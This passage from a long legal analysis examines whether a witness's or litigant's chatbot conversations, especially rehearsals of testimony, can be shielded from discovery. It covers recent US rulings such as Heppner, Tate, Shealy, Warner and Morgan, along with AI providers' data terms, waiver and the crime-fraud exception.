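In *Heppner*, Judge Rakoff assumed for the sake of argument that the defendant had created his documents with Claude in anticipation of litigation. He still denied them work-product protection, because no lawyer had asked for them and they did not show the defence lawyers' strategy. The lawyers had conceded that the documents did not reflect their strategy when Heppner created them, though they affected it later.

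Rakoff took this test from Second Circuit decisions, which describe the doctrine as covering material prepared "by or at the behest of counsel". When a client holds the papers, those decisions require a real, not speculative, concern that disclosure would expose the lawyer's thinking. Rakoff acknowledged that non-lawyers can create work product, but he treated the protection of lawyers' thinking as the purpose that limits the doctrine.

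Heppner's best precedent was *Shih v. Petal Card* (2021), a civil case from the same district. The plaintiff had communicated with a lawyer, who later became her husband, in preparation for litigation. A magistrate judge let her withhold those communications without proof that he was acting as her lawyer at the time or that another lawyer had directed the work. Rakoff disagreed because he thought that protecting material prepared without a lawyer's direction undermined the doctrine's purpose of giving lawyers a private space to develop theories and strategy.

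Heppner also relied on Federal Rule of Criminal Procedure 16(b)(2)(A). A defendant who obtains evidence from the prosecution before trial may have to provide some in return, but this rule exempts reports, memoranda and other documents that the defendant made "during the case's investigation or defense". Rakoff held that the exemption did not apply because FBI agents had seized the documents under a search warrant and prosecutors had not requested them in discovery. The defence did not dispute that the warrant was valid.

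Neither of the courier's practice sessions would pass Rakoff's test, because her lawyer didn't ask for either. If her lawyer had told her to spend an hour answering mock cross-examination questions on the firm's chatbot, she could say that the log was created at her lawyer's request. Her argument for work product protection would then be stronger than her argument for attorney-client privilege, which would also require her to show that the session helped her lawyer advise her.

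The test could also protect part of a session that no lawyer requested. Suppose the courier types, "My lawyer wants me to keep my answers short when they ask about my old back injury." That sentence reflects her lawyer's strategy, so Rakoff's second reason for denying protection would not apply to it. She might still waive the protection by sharing the advice with a chatbot company.

### The argument that parties have their own work product

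Roth and Wexler think Rakoff got the doctrine wrong. In civil cases, the wording of Rule 26(b)(3) strongly supports their view. It covers documents prepared "by or for" a party and separately mentions the party's representative. If every document needed a lawyer's direction, there would be little reason to mention preparation by the party.

They overstate their case when they write that Rakoff assumed the doctrine covers only material that attorneys create. He accepted that it can cover material from other people. Their better objection is that he used the doctrine's purpose to add a condition that the rule does not contain.

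Rakoff did not discuss Rule 26(b)(3), and did not need to in a criminal case. According to Mondaq's *Are Your Conversations With AI Shielded From Discovery?*, the magistrate judge in *Morgan v. V2X* distinguished *Heppner* partly on this ground. The plaintiff in that Colorado case had used AI and had no lawyer. The judge also reasoned that a self-represented person is both party and advocate, so there is no gap between client and lawyer like the one that hurt Heppner. But *Heppner* may still matter in civil cases. Rakoff rejected *Shih*, a civil case, because of his view of the doctrine's purpose, and a judge in a civil suit could adopt the same view.

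Some appeals courts have been stricter than Rakoff. Roth and Wexler acknowledge that the Fifth Circuit held in *United States v. Davis* (1981), citing *Nobles*, that material a client prepares can never be work product. In 2017 a federal court in Alabama applied similar Eleventh Circuit law and refused to protect notes that a defendant had emailed to himself about topics to discuss with his lawyers. Those notes closely resemble the list of difficult questions that the courier made for her lawyer. A federal court that follows *Davis* would have to reject her claim to both sessions, regardless of its view of chatbots.

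For criminal cases, Roth and Wexler rely on the wording of Rule 16, which expressly covers documents "made by the defendant" and has no exception for substantial need. That wording supports their claim that the law recognises a defendant's own preparation, but it doesn't rebut Rakoff's narrower point that the rule limits discovery requests, while the FBI used a warrant. Roth and Wexler concede that the government could have executed the warrant anyway and might have shown a substantial need for the exchanges. They object that neither side could properly argue those issues because of Rakoff's view of the doctrine. On either reading, a defendant who rehearses with a chatbot before testifying has a good objection to a discovery request but a much weaker one to a search.

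Roth and Wexler also argue from fairness. They describe a poor defendant without a lawyer who has to assess a plea offer, write an opening statement and plan cross-examinations. If the government could read his chatbot conversations before trial, it could devastate his defence, even though it could not have obtained the same prompts from a lawyer.

The argument from fairness is strongest for legal strategy. The answers a witness practises will later become evidence, so the other side has a legitimate interest in knowing whether they come from the witness's own memory. A judge could reasonably think this interest justifies less secrecy for a rehearsal than for a draft opening statement. But Rule 26(b)(3) does not distinguish between the two. It covers preparation "for trial", which normally includes preparing to testify. A judge can better weigh the other side's interest under the exception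 for substantial need, which doesn't require deciding that a rehearsal was never work product.

### Texas protects an executive's chats

On 3 June 2026, a Texas judge adopted the broad view in *Tate Group Automotive v. Legacy Automotive Capital*. The defendants wanted the ChatGPT conversations of Kris Tate, a non-lawyer executive of the plaintiff company. They argued that a non-lawyer's chats could not be work product and that, even if they could, using ChatGPT had waived any protection.

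Judge Dorfman of the Texas Business Court read the conversations privately and mostly ruled for the plaintiff. The Texas rule covers material and mental impressions from preparation for litigation "by or for a party". He held that this includes a party's own preparation, whether or not a lawyer took part. He also rejected the waiver argument, agreeing with *Morgan* and with *Warner v. Gilbarco*, the Michigan ruling.

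According to National Law Review's *Everything’s Bigger in Texas, Including Work Product Protection for AI Chats*, Dorfman ordered the plaintiff to produce a few pages from one document because they were not work product. He also ordered it to disclose which discovery materials it had shared with ChatGPT. *Texas Business Court*, by the law firm Haynes Boone, reports that the plaintiff had to identify those materials by Bates number, the serial number lawyers stamp on each page they exchange.

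Haynes Boone also reports that the court called the Texas wording broader than a "federal standard requiring attorney direction". That phrase fairly describes *Heppner* but not Rule 26(b)(3), which also covers documents prepared by or for a party. The Texas rule does go further in protecting mental impressions that a party develops. Rakoff never decided in *Heppner* whether sharing material with a chatbot waives work-product protection, because he held that the documents did not qualify for it. Another law firm, Foley & Lardner, nevertheless presents *Tate* and *Heppner* as opposite answers to that question.

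Dorfman's reasoning applies easily to practice testimony. If a party's own preparation for trial is work product, so is the party's mock cross-examination. Dorfman read the chats in private, so outsiders can't tell whether Tate practised testimony in them. If the courier had uploaded the warehouse company's maintenance records to make the chatbot's questions more realistic, a disclosure order like his might require her to identify those records, even if she could withhold the questions and her answers.

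*Tate* is limited as a precedent. The Texas Lawbook notes that the ruling is a non-final minute entry, a short record of a judge's decision, and shows how the Business Court approaches the question without settling it. The ruling also interprets a state rule, while a federal court in Texas is within the Fifth Circuit and would have to address *Davis*. Texas state and federal courts could therefore disagree about whether the same executive's chats are protected from disclosure to the other side.

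### Massachusetts denies protection to a girlfriend's documents

Thirteen days after *Tate*, Judge Squires-Lee of the Massachusetts Superior Court ruled the other way on different facts in *Shealy v. Seaside Investments*. Earl Wade Shealy was in a dispute over the sale of a gas station in Boston. When Seaside sent him a letter alleging he was in default, he forwarded it to his girlfriend, Debbi Fields. She uploaded documents to ChatGPT, used it to write a reply and other documents, and emailed him the results. She testified that she was merely "like a Xerox". Shealy had a lawyer, but neither he nor Fields consulted one about this work.

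Judge Squires-Lee ordered Shealy to produce the ChatGPT material. Nixon Peabody's *Lessons from Shealy v. Seaside* (2026) explains that the state's rule, like the federal one, lists the kinds of people who count as a party's representative. Squires-Lee held that friends and romantic partners do not count if they have "absolutely no substantive connection to the litigation or to plaintiffs' counsel". In her view, including them would expand the doctrine "without meaningful limitation". She held that ChatGPT was not Shealy's representative either.

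Shealy had a textual argument that did not depend on Fields's status. The rule covers documents prepared for a party, and Fields had ChatGPT write the reply for him. If only a representative can prepare a document for a party, the word "for" adds very little. The best response is the judge's concern about limits, since almost any email from a friend with advice about a lawsuit is in some sense prepared for a party.

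Squires-Lee distinguished *Morgan* and *Warner* because the people using AI in those cases had no lawyers, while Shealy had "sophisticated, capable counsel". She found his case closer to *Heppner*. She therefore applied Rakoff's reasoning in a civil case, under a rule that names the party, which Roth and Wexler think a court should not do.

Law firms disagree about how broad the ruling is. Epstein Becker Green's *Powerful Tool but Not an Attorney* says it denies protection to AI output in general unless it was generated for a lawyer or at a lawyer's direction. Nixon Peabody reads it more narrowly, saying the judge indicated, but did not hold, that documents a party generates alone may also fall outside the doctrine. The narrower reading fits the holding better, because the judge referred specifically to queries "by a party's romantic partner".

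If the courier asked her brother to run the mock cross-examination on his own account and send her the best answers, her position would be close to Shealy's. If she typed the questions herself, *Shealy* would be a warning but not a direct precedent. Either way, it is a trial court decision and does not bind other judges. Gunderson Dettmer found that most of the rulings protecting AI-assisted material involve self-represented people or a state rule that expressly covers parties. In federal court, the wording of the rule would support the courier, but because she has a lawyer, there are few rulings about people in her position.

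### Lawyers' own prompts

Squires-Lee also held that ChatGPT's output was not opinion work product. She wrote that "AI is a tool, not a person," and that nothing it produces discloses the mental impressions of an attorney or other representative. Her reasoning is persuasive for a letter that ChatGPT wrote with no lawyer involved, but as a general statement about chatbots, it conflicts with earlier rulings about lawyers' use of them.

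In *Tremblay v. OpenAI* (2024), a copyright case in California, the plaintiffs' lawyers had questioned ChatGPT while investigating their claims. OpenAI argued that the prompts and outputs were at most fact work product. Inside Class Actions' *A Closer Look* (2026), from a law firm's blog, reports that the court rejected this argument. The lawyers had written the prompts, which contained their "mental impressions and opinions about how to interrogate" the tool, so the material could qualify as opinion work product.

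Another judge in the same district agreed with *Tremblay* in *Concord Music Group v. Anthropic* (2025). Anthropic had demanded every prompt the music companies typed to Claude while investigating before suing. Mondaq's *Are AI Chatbot Prompts Discoverable?* reports that the companies had already produced 5,000 pairs of prompts and outputs that their complaint relied on. The court held that relying on those pairs had waived protection for them. It did not make the companies produce the rest, because Anthropic had not shown that the companies would use that material to prove their case.

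*Tremblay* also applies to a lawyer who uses a chatbot to prepare a witness. If the courier's lawyer asks the chatbot to write twenty hostile questions about the old back injury, the prompt shows what the lawyer fears and the questions show much the same, so both have a good claim to the strongest protection. If the courier types the same request without telling her lawyer, no attorney's thinking went into it, and the federal rule gives her ordinary protection at best.

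*Concord* suggests a risk for a witness who wants to use a helpful part of the log. If the company accuses the courier of inventing her story, she might produce the opening message of a practice session to show that she described the accident the same way weeks earlier. She would give up protection for that message, and the company would then argue that it needs the rest of the session to judge the message fairly. *Concord* favours limiting the disclosure to what she relied on, but that ruling came early in the case and concerned thousands of separate exchanges, not parts of a single conversation.

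### The parts of a practice session

A single rehearsal can contain facts, personal worries, legal advice and text that the chatbot wrote. Under the broader reading of Rule 26(b)(3), the whole log can be work product, but an opponent's chance of obtaining a passage depends on what that passage contains.

Like attorney-client privilege, work-product protection does not cover the facts themselves. The courier may be able to withhold a message saying she was looking at her phone when the forklift reversed, but she has to answer truthfully if the company's lawyer asks where she was looking.

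Her description of the accident in the log is therefore ordinary work product. A message such as "I think the horn came first, but I could have it backwards" is probably ordinary work product too, because it concerns her memory of an event and not her assessment of the lawsuit, even though it resembles a mental impression in describing her state of mind. This is awkward for witnesses because the messages most useful for cross-examination, such as an early account or an admission of doubt, are among those with the weaker protection.

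A message such as "I'm scared they'll ask about my back, because I think that's where we lose" gives the courier's opinion of the case. If she had no lawyer, some courts would treat it as opinion work product. Because she has one, her opinion gets only ordinary protection under the federal rule, which reserves opinion protection for a party's "attorney or other representative." A judge might still see little reason to order its disclosure. According to National Law Review's *An Expert’s AI History Is Not an Open Book*, a federal court in Nevada in September 2026 protected an expert witness's use of ChatGPT to anticipate deposition questions, because the outline it produced would reveal his priorities and areas of concern. That reasoning fits the courier's list of feared questions well, but different provisions apply to experts.

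Anything the witness repeats from her lawyer has the best claim to the strongest protection, unless she has waived it. A judge who ordered her to produce the chat log could black out those sentences.

The chatbot's own text is harder to classify. Its practice questions may disclose what the courier told it, just as Claude's answers to Heppner presumably revealed the gist of his prompts, as Roth and Wexler observe. A judge who protects the courier's prompts may need to protect those questions too. A suggested answer such as "The horn sounded first" has a weaker claim to protection. It can meet the basic test because the chatbot produced it for a party who was preparing to testify, but it contains no lawyer's thinking and may not even contain the courier's own recollection. If a judge has to choose which parts of a rehearsal must be disclosed, the suggested answers are strong candidates.

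The warehouse employee has an additional problem because he is a non-party witness, and the rule protects preparation by or for a party or its representative.

### Substantial need when the witness can answer questions

The company can depose the courier, which makes it difficult to show substantial need for the log of her practice session. Its lawyer can ask what she saw, how sure she is, and whether anyone or anything helped her with her answers. If her sworn testimony gives the company the same information, it doesn't need the log.

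The company needs a reason to think that the log contains something important that it cannot get by questioning the witness. A general hope of finding an inconsistency should not be enough, because every opponent could claim that a witness's private notes might contradict her testimony, and accepting that claim would leave ordinary work product almost unprotected.

The courier's loss of memory could supply one. Suppose she expected to sue from the start and typed a detailed account two days after the accident, but at her deposition eighteen months later she answers "I don't remember" to most questions about the horn. Further questioning will not restore what she knew in the first week. The company could argue that nothing else is equivalent to the early account, and its argument would be stronger if she had died or become too ill to testify. The night-before session would not help in the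 same way, because it records her memory only a few hours before the deposition.

The importance of the disputed fact also matters. If a security camera recorded the forklift and the horn, the company can use the recording. If only the courier can say which came first, her earlier account is much harder to replace.

A chatbot's effect on the testimony could be another reason. Suppose the courier says at the deposition that the horn definitely came after the impact, then admits that she practised with ChatGPT, that it rewrote some of her answers, and that she can't remember her original wording. The company can question her about the practice session, but she can't reproduce an hour of text from memory. The log may be the only reliable evidence of whether she was that certain before ChatGPT rewrote her answers.

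The courier could reply that witnesses also forget what their lawyers said in practice sessions, and that this doesn't entitle opponents to the lawyers' notes. The objection is serious, but those notes usually show the lawyer's thinking and so have the stronger protection, which substantial need does not ordinarily overcome. When the courier practises alone, the chatbot's suggestions don't show any lawyer's thinking. A judge could order her to produce the exchanges in which the chatbot reworded her account of the horn, and let her withhold the list of questions she was afraid of.

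## Whether sharing material with a chatbot gives up protection

Substantial need matters only if the log is still protected. The warehouse company would probably argue first that the courier waived any protection by typing her account into a system that another company runs. Whether that argument succeeds depends mainly on which protection she claims, because attorney-client privilege is much easier to lose than work-product protection.

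### Two tests for waiver

Attorney-client privilege lets clients speak to lawyers in confidence. A client who repeats the conversation to an outsider gives up that confidence and usually loses the privilege, even if the outsider would never help the other side. The work-product doctrine exists to stop one side from taking the other's preparation, so a party normally loses its protection only by disclosing the material to an adversary or in a way that makes an adversary likely to get it. A&O Shearman's *Legal Privilege In The Age Of AI* (2026), a law firm's overview, describes the two tests in much the same terms.

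If the courier told her brother what her lawyer had advised about her old back injury, she would probably waive the privilege in that advice. Her list of questions she feared would normally remain protected as work product even if she showed it to him.

Judges in the chatbot cases cite two appeals court decisions that show how the adversary test works. In *United States v. AT&T* (1980), MCI had given the Justice Department documents from its own lawsuit against AT&T. The D.C. Circuit held that MCI had not waived work-product protection, because the department was also suing AT&T. In *In re Columbia/HCA* (2002), a hospital company had given internal audits to the Justice Department while the department was investigating its billing. The Sixth Circuit held that the company had waived both attorney-client privilege and work-product protection, even against private parties and even though the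 department had promised confidentiality.

A chatbot company such as OpenAI fits neither pattern, because it has no common interest with the courier and isn't investigating or suing her. To prove that she gave up protection, the warehouse company's lawyer would have to show that typing the text into ChatGPT made the warehouse company likely to get it.

### *Warner*: tools, not persons

In *Warner v. Gilbarco* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan became the first to reject that argument. Sohyon Warner was suing her former employer without a lawyer after her earlier lawyers withdrew. The defendants questioned her at length about AI in her deposition, then asked the court to make her hand over everything about her use of AI tools in the lawsuit. They argued that she had waived work-product protection by using ChatGPT.

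Magistrate Judge Patti refused. He held that a party waives work-product protection only by giving the material to an adversary or by sharing it "in a way likely to get in an adversary's hand". He described ChatGPT and similar programs as "tools, not persons, even if they may have administrators somewhere in the background". He also accepted Warner's argument that the defendants' theory would destroy work-product protection in nearly every modern drafting environment. The defendants' only support for the theory was a legal news service article containing rhetorical questions.

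The waiver ruling was one of several reasons for the result. The defendants had filed their motion eighteen days after discovery closed, and Patti denied it as untimely. In the alternative, he found the material irrelevant, or at most marginally relevant and out of proportion to the needs of the case. He told the defendants that their "preoccupation with Plaintiff's use of AI needs to abate". Above the Law, a legal news site, attributes part of the ruling to the judge's irritation.

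It also criticises Patti for concluding without analysis that the material was unlikely to reach the defendants, although Rakoff had relied on the provider keeping chats and training on them. The law firm Proskauer also notes that Patti did not examine ChatGPT's terms. The criticism is fair, but it may not change the result. A provider can keep a chat for years without showing it to the user's opponent. Training creates some risk that a later model will repeat a passage, but the opponent would have to get the model to produce that passage and then recognise it.

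The adversary test matters more to the ruling than the phrase "tools, not persons", though the phrase has attracted more attention. Even if ChatGPT were a person, it would not be Warner's adversary. Perkins Coie's *Heppner and Gilbarco*, a law firm's comparison of the two rulings, equates drafting with a chatbot to using a word processor, search engine or legal research database. If a court took that comparison literally, typing to a chatbot would not be a disclosure at all, and a client could keep her attorney-client privilege too. Patti did not go that far, because the work-product doctrine was enough to decide the motion.

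His reasoning on waiver applies to a rehearsal with little change. OpenAI is no more an adversary when the courier describes the horn to its chatbot than when a litigant uses it to draft a motion. His finding on relevance applies less easily, because a witness's account of the accident bears directly on her testimony, whereas how a litigant drafted a brief rarely matters to the outcome. The Employer Handbook's *The Civil Case That Brings Some Sanity to the AI Privilege Debate* (2026), a post on an employment-law blog, contrasts a general question about hostile workplaces with a prompt that gives a date, a cut bonus and a complaint. According to the post, the argument for discovery will likely get stronger when prompts contain such facts and the user's credibility is in dispute, though the post is about chats from before a lawsuit.

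### *Morgan* and the comparison with email

Seven weeks after *Warner*, the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado gave a fuller explanation in *Morgan v. V2X, Inc.* (2026). Archie Morgan, who had no lawyer, was suing V2X for discrimination. Magistrate Judge Dominguez Braswell accepted that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini collect users' data for training and other purposes, but held that this did not remove every expectation of privacy or automatically waive protection.

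She pointed out that nearly all electronic communication passes through other companies' systems, and asked whether everyone with a Gmail account had given up confidentiality. In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), the Sixth Circuit had found a reasonable expectation of privacy in emails that a provider stores. She acknowledged that those cases concern police searches but thought the principle was informative. She considered the argument for privacy arguably stronger with chatbots, because they simulate empathy and invite people to confide.

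Rakoff had instead quoted a January 2026 ruling in the copyright litigation against OpenAI, which found that users have no substantial privacy interest in conversations they voluntarily disclose to a platform and the platform keeps in the normal course of business. In June, a New York court agreed more with *Morgan*. Mondaq's *Subpoena for AI Prompts of Pro Se Civil Litigant Denied* reports that the judge in *Assini v. Hayward* found that a self-represented litigant had a reasonable expectation of some privacy in their prompts.

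Dominguez Braswell also applied the adversary test, so she did not need to settle the privacy question. She thought it highly unlikely that an opponent would get the chats "absent some legal process to compel it". The exception for legal process is important because, if a possible subpoena counted as a likely disclosure, an opponent could defeat the protection just by demanding the material.

Morgan still had to name any AI platform he had used with V2X's confidential documents. V2X wanted to know which tool he was using, and he claimed that the name was itself work product. The judge accepted that naming a tool might reveal strategy in some cases, but found that he had not explained how it would in his. Because he appeared to have already put the documents into some system, she gave him ten days to comply. The courier could face the same order if she uploaded the warehouse company's confidential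 records.

In April, a federal court in New Mexico followed *Morgan* in *Tym v. Cerno*. According to the summary in Damien Charlotin's database, the court held that interacting with AI does not automatically forfeit work-product protection, and that the protection may cover a self-represented plaintiff's chats if he used them to prepare filings or "for hearings". People without lawyers often argue and testify at the same hearing, so preparing for one can include practising testimony. But the summary is worded conditionally, and the court does not appear to have examined particular chats.

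In *Tate*, a Texas judge rejected the argument that a non-lawyer "necessarily" waives protection by sharing information with ChatGPT, according to Foley & Lardner's *Texas Business Court Weighs In on Discoverability of AI Prompts* (2026). The ruling leaves room for a court to find waiver on facts less favorable to the user, such as when the user posts a chat through a public link.

### A lawyer's advice in the prompt

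None of these rulings upheld attorney-client privilege for anything a user typed. The main statement on this is a footnote in *Heppner* about information that the defendant had learned from his lawyers and typed into Claude. Rakoff wrote that, even if some of it was privileged, Heppner waived the privilege by sharing it with Claude, as he would have by telling "any other third party". He added that, given Anthropic's privacy policy, Heppner could not reasonably expect his inputs to stay confidential.

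The first of these reasons would apply to any outside provider, even one that had promised secrecy in a negotiated contract. The second depends on consumer terms. Rakoff didn't say whether the first would have been enough by itself, so lawyers can't tell from the footnote whether an enterprise tool would have preserved the privilege. He was also briefly answering a point the defence had made in passing, after he had already held that the exchanges were not privileged.

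The first reason is too broad on its own, because lawyers and clients routinely exchange privileged emails through Google's and Microsoft's servers, and courts don't ordinarily treat that as disclosure to either company. The second reason has better support in older cases. A&O Shearman compares consumer chatbots with the workplace email system in *Scott v. Beth Israel Medical Center* (2007), where a doctor wrote to his lawyer through his employer's account. The New York court held that the privilege did not cover his emails, because the employer's policy disclaimed any privacy and he had reason to know about the policy. On that view, the chatbot's terms matter more than the involvement of an outside company.

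The footnote is most relevant to a witness who repeats her lawyer's advice to a chatbot, as in the courier's sentence about her lawyer wanting short answers on her back injury. Under Rakoff's reasoning, she waives the privilege in that advice by typing it into a consumer chatbot. But under the adversary test in *Warner* and *Morgan*, the sentence could keep its work-product protection because no adversary has seen it. Protecting it on that ground would be consistent with the footnote, which addresses only the privilege.

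### The providers' terms

The relevant terms cover training, retention, disclosure to outsiders and deletion. *Heppner Shows Attorney-Client Privilege’s Fragility in AI Era* (Bloomberg Government, 2026), by three lawyers at Milbank, compares the main consumer policies on disclosure. The comparison below adds the companies' published retention periods.

| Consumer product | Training on chats | Disclosure to outsiders | Retention and deletion |
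|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes, according to A&O Shearman, though users can opt out | To authorities, "industry peers" and others at OpenAI's discretion, according to Bloomberg Government | Ordinary chats stay until the user deletes them |
| Claude | If the user allows it, and for feedback and flagged chats | In any manner the law permits, according to Bloomberg Government | Deleted chats leave storage within 30 days, but flagged chats can remain for two years |
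| Gemini | Yes, according to Bloomberg Government | When reasonably necessary to comply with law or legal process | 18 months by default, and up to three years for chats that reviewers have read |

Users' settings can change these answers. Anthropic's *Updates to Our Consumer Terms*, which describes changes made in 2025, sets a 30-day retention period for people who decline training, instead of five years. Anthropic doesn't use deleted conversations for future training. Its *Model Training Notice* lists chats that its systems flag for breaking its usage policy as a separate source of training data. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Privacy Policy*, an outside tracker's analysis of the version effective from 8 July 2026, reports that opting out doesn't prevent training on flagged chats. A witness who has switched off training therefore can't be sure that Anthropic will never train on a particular chat.

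Rakoff quoted the policy as it stood on 19 February 2025 and did not discuss Heppner's account settings. According to Bloomberg Government, prosecutors had offered no documents showing which terms governed his account, and Rakoff ruled before the defence could file a written response. A witness in a later case could present the account settings and the terms in force on the day of the chat.

Enterprise products use separate contracts. An archived version of Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* does not apply to personal data that Anthropic processes for commercial customers, such as data a customer's employee types into a prompt. The customer decides how that data may be used. The Milbank lawyers warn that consumer privacy policies can govern some products with professional-sounding names, and give Gemini Enterprise Starter, ChatGPT Pro and Claude Team as examples. Anthropic's archived policy, however,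 lists Claude Team among its commercial services. A witness whose employer provides the account would need to see the contract itself.

The term most damaging to a witness may be the provider's right to disclose chats voluntarily. The policy in *Heppner* let Anthropic give data to third parties in connection with disputes or litigation, even without a subpoena. In a civil case, the courier can argue that Anthropic is very unlikely to send her chats to a warehouse company that merely asks for them. That argument is harder for a criminal defendant who rehearses testimony with a chatbot, because the adversary is the government and the same policy named government authorities among the possible recipients. Someone suing OpenAI who practised with ChatGPT would be in an even weaker position, because they would be giving their preparation directly to their adversary.

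### What courts have used the terms to decide

In *Heppner*, the provider's terms let it train on and disclose users' conversations, which was one reason the court found that they lacked the confidentiality attorney-client privilege requires. The *Warner* court did not discuss the provider's terms, and the *Morgan* court found that data collection alone did not waive work-product protection. McGuireWoods nevertheless expects providers' confidentiality disclaimers to become the main point of dispute over work product.

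Courts have relied more heavily on such terms to decide what litigants may upload. In *Morgan*, both sides wanted new wording for the protective order, which limits what each side can do with the other's confidential documents. Dominguez Braswell rejected both proposals and wrote her own. Under her wording, nobody may put confidential information into an AI tool unless a contract bars the provider from storing or using it for training and from disclosing it to anyone not essential to the service. The contract must also let the user delete the information on request, and the user must keep written proof of these terms.

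She recognised that the order would rule out most free and low-cost chatbots, and that Morgan probably couldn't afford an enterprise account. She therefore warned the parties not to label too much material confidential, and let Morgan use any chatbot for work that didn't involve material labelled that way.

Five days earlier, a federal court in Kansas had gone further in *Jeffries v. Harcros Chemicals*. According to Damien Charlotin's database, the court's order bars the parties from putting any discovery material into "open" AI tools but allows "closed" ones. The defendants argued that open tools continually train on what people submit, so a document submitted by mistake could not be retrieved. The plaintiffs objected that the restriction was burdensome and violated the First Amendment. The court agreed with the defendants, and also cited privacy law and the risk of exposing critical infrastructure.

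*Generative AI in Discovery*, an analysis by the law firm Sidley, treats *Morgan* and *Jeffries* as rulings on how to manage confidentiality risks through protective orders, which is a separate question from waiver. A litigant who breaks such an order may face sanctions for exposing the other side's secrets, but that doesn't necessarily mean their own preparation loses protection. The "open" and "closed" labels are also imprecise. A consumer chatbot doesn't publish what people type, although the UK's Upper Tribunal assumed in *Munir* that putting documents into ChatGPT places them in the public domain.

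The claim that an enterprise contract preserves attorney-client privilege is still mostly a prediction. The Milbank lawyers assert that enterprise tools would satisfy the confidentiality requirement in *Heppner*, and Baker Botts' *Your AI Conversations May Not Be Privileged* suggests that contractual guarantees could make a difference. Haynes Boone's *Work Product Protection Can Extend to a Litigant’s AI Conversations* (2026) calls the theory untested. In late October, Gunderson Dettmer wrote that such terms may support a claim of confidentiality but do not create either protection. The prediction is reasonable because Rakoff emphasised the consumer policy. But a good contract addresses only confidentiality, and the courier would still have to show that her practice session was connected with getting advice from her lawyer.

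### How far a waiver spreads

If typing one sentence of advice waives the privilege, the courier could also lose protection for other conversations with her lawyer. A&O Shearman warns that a waiver can extend to the whole subject matter of a disclosure. Federal Rule of Evidence 502(a) limits this kind of waiver to cases where the party waived protection intentionally, the disclosed and undisclosed material concern the same subject, and the two "ought in fairness to be considered together". The rule's drafters had in mind a party who presents protected material selectively and misleadingly.

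But Rule 502(a) applies only to disclosures made in a federal proceeding or to a federal office or agency, so it doesn't cover typing to a chatbot at home. Older case law governs that kind of disclosure, and some of it would help the courier. In *In re von Bulow* (1987), the lawyer Alan Dershowitz had published a book recounting conversations with his client Claus von Bulow. The Second Circuit held that von Bulow had waived the privilege only for what the book revealed, because he had not used the conversations in court to his opponent's disadvantage.

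By that reasoning, the company could get the sentence about short answers, but not the rest of the meeting where her lawyer gave the advice. She would lose more by pasting in her lawyer's entire email. Baker Botts reads *Heppner* as suggesting that this could waive the privilege in the email itself, as well as in the chatbot's output.

Rule 502(a) becomes relevant if she uses the log in a federal lawsuit. She might, for example, produce an early message in which she says the horn came after the impact but withhold a later one in which she doubts it. She would have produced the first message intentionally, and both messages concern the horn. Fairness would also favour disclosing the second message, because the first alone would mislead the jury. Her list of worries about her back concerns a different subject, so the waiver should not extend to it.

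A witness could not easily rely on the part of Rule 502 that excuses inadvertent disclosure. It covers only disclosures in a federal proceeding or to a federal agency, and a person who types a message on purpose has not disclosed it by accident, even if she misunderstood the privacy terms. Rule 502(d) might be more useful, because it lets a federal judge order that a disclosure "connected with the litigation pending before the court" waives nothing, in that case or any other. Lawyers mostly seek such orders for documents they give the other side. A party could ask for one that covers the use of a named chatbot, but a judge might decide that the rule was not meant for private preparation.

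### Asking a chatbot to invent testimony

A witness can also lose protection because of what she uses the chatbot for. Under the crime-fraud exception, attorney-client privilege does not cover communications that a client uses to further a crime or fraud, and federal courts also apply the exception to work product. The exception doesn't depend on disclosure to an outsider, so it can apply even if an enterprise contract covers the chatbot. Knowingly lying under oath about something material is perjury, so the exception can cover chats in which a witness rehearses such lies.

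Suppose the courier remembers hearing the horn before the impact and types, "Write me a believable story where it never sounded, and make it hard to disprove." If she then tells that story at her deposition, the company has a strong argument for obtaining the exchange. A client who deceives a lawyer into helping with a fraud loses privilege for those communications even if the lawyer is innocent. A court could apply the same reasoning to a chatbot, even if nothing the courier typed showed that the story was false.

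Federal appeals courts word the standard for the crime-fraud exception differently. The Second Circuit requires probable cause to believe that someone committed or attempted a crime or fraud and that the communication furthered it. A message that merely provides evidence of a crime is not enough. If the courier asks what the penalty for perjury is, she is asking about the law, and a truthful answer may persuade her not to lie. In a 1997 decision, *In re Sealed Case*, the D.C. Circuit also required the client to have carried out the crime or fraud. There, the exception would not apply if she asked for the false story but then testified truthfully.

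Most rehearsals that distort testimony would fall outside the exception. A witness who types "make me sound sure" may only want to speak more clearly. If the chatbot turns "I think the horn came first" into a firm statement and she comes to believe it, her testimony may be wrong, but she hasn't knowingly lied. The company would instead have to show substantial need to get that exchange.

An opponent who hasn't seen the log also has to give the judge a reason to read it. In *United States v. Zolin* (1989), the Supreme Court allowed judges to read disputed communications privately to decide whether the exception applies, but the party seeking them must first present enough facts for a reasonable person to believe in good faith that the review may reveal evidence that it does. A changed account probably isn't enough, since honest witnesses also change their minds. If the courier had told a paramedic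 that the horn sounded, then denied it under oath and admitted that ChatGPT had "helped with the story", the company would have a much better case for a private review.

Even if the exception applied, the judge would not have to release the whole log. The Fourth Circuit, for example, protects a lawyer's opinion work product unless the lawyer knew of the client's crime or fraud or took part in it. The courier might have to hand over her request for a false story, but the judge could black out a sentence about her unsuspecting lawyer's strategy.

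## How protection depends on who the witness is

Many witnesses have no protection to waive, because the rules on privilege and work product mostly protect parties and their lawyers. Whether the other side can obtain a chat log can therefore depend on who typed it. For example, the warehouse employee's log could be protected or not depending on his role in the case, even if every word stayed the same, from his first account of the horn to his remark about the brake complaints.

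The comparison below assumes that federal rules apply, that he practised alone and that nobody asked him to.

| Who typed the log | Best available protection | Who can claim it | Main open question |
|---|---|---|---|
| A party with a lawyer | Ordinary work product | The party | Whether a lawyer must have asked for the session |
| A party without a lawyer | Work product, perhaps with the stronger protection for opinions | The party | Whether rulings about legal research and court filings extend to practice testimony |
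| An employee of the defendant company | Privilege for the company lawyer's advice, and a weaker claim to work product for the rest | The company | Whether he was preparing for the company or only for himself |
| A bystander | Usually none, though a judge can limit disclosure | The bystander can ask for limits | Whether courts will go beyond the wording of the work-product rule |
| A prosecution witness | Usually none, except for privileged passages | Whoever holds the privilege | Whether the chat is his "statement" and whether the government possesses it |
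| A retained expert | Special rules for draft reports and lawyers' communications, which rarely fit a chat | The party that retained the expert | Whether practice after the report is open to discovery |

### A party to the lawsuit

If the courier sued the man personally as well as the company, and the company's lawyer represented both defendants, the man's position would resemble the courier's. He would have to rely on work-product protection for the session, and a judge who followed *Heppner* or *Davis* would deny that protection.

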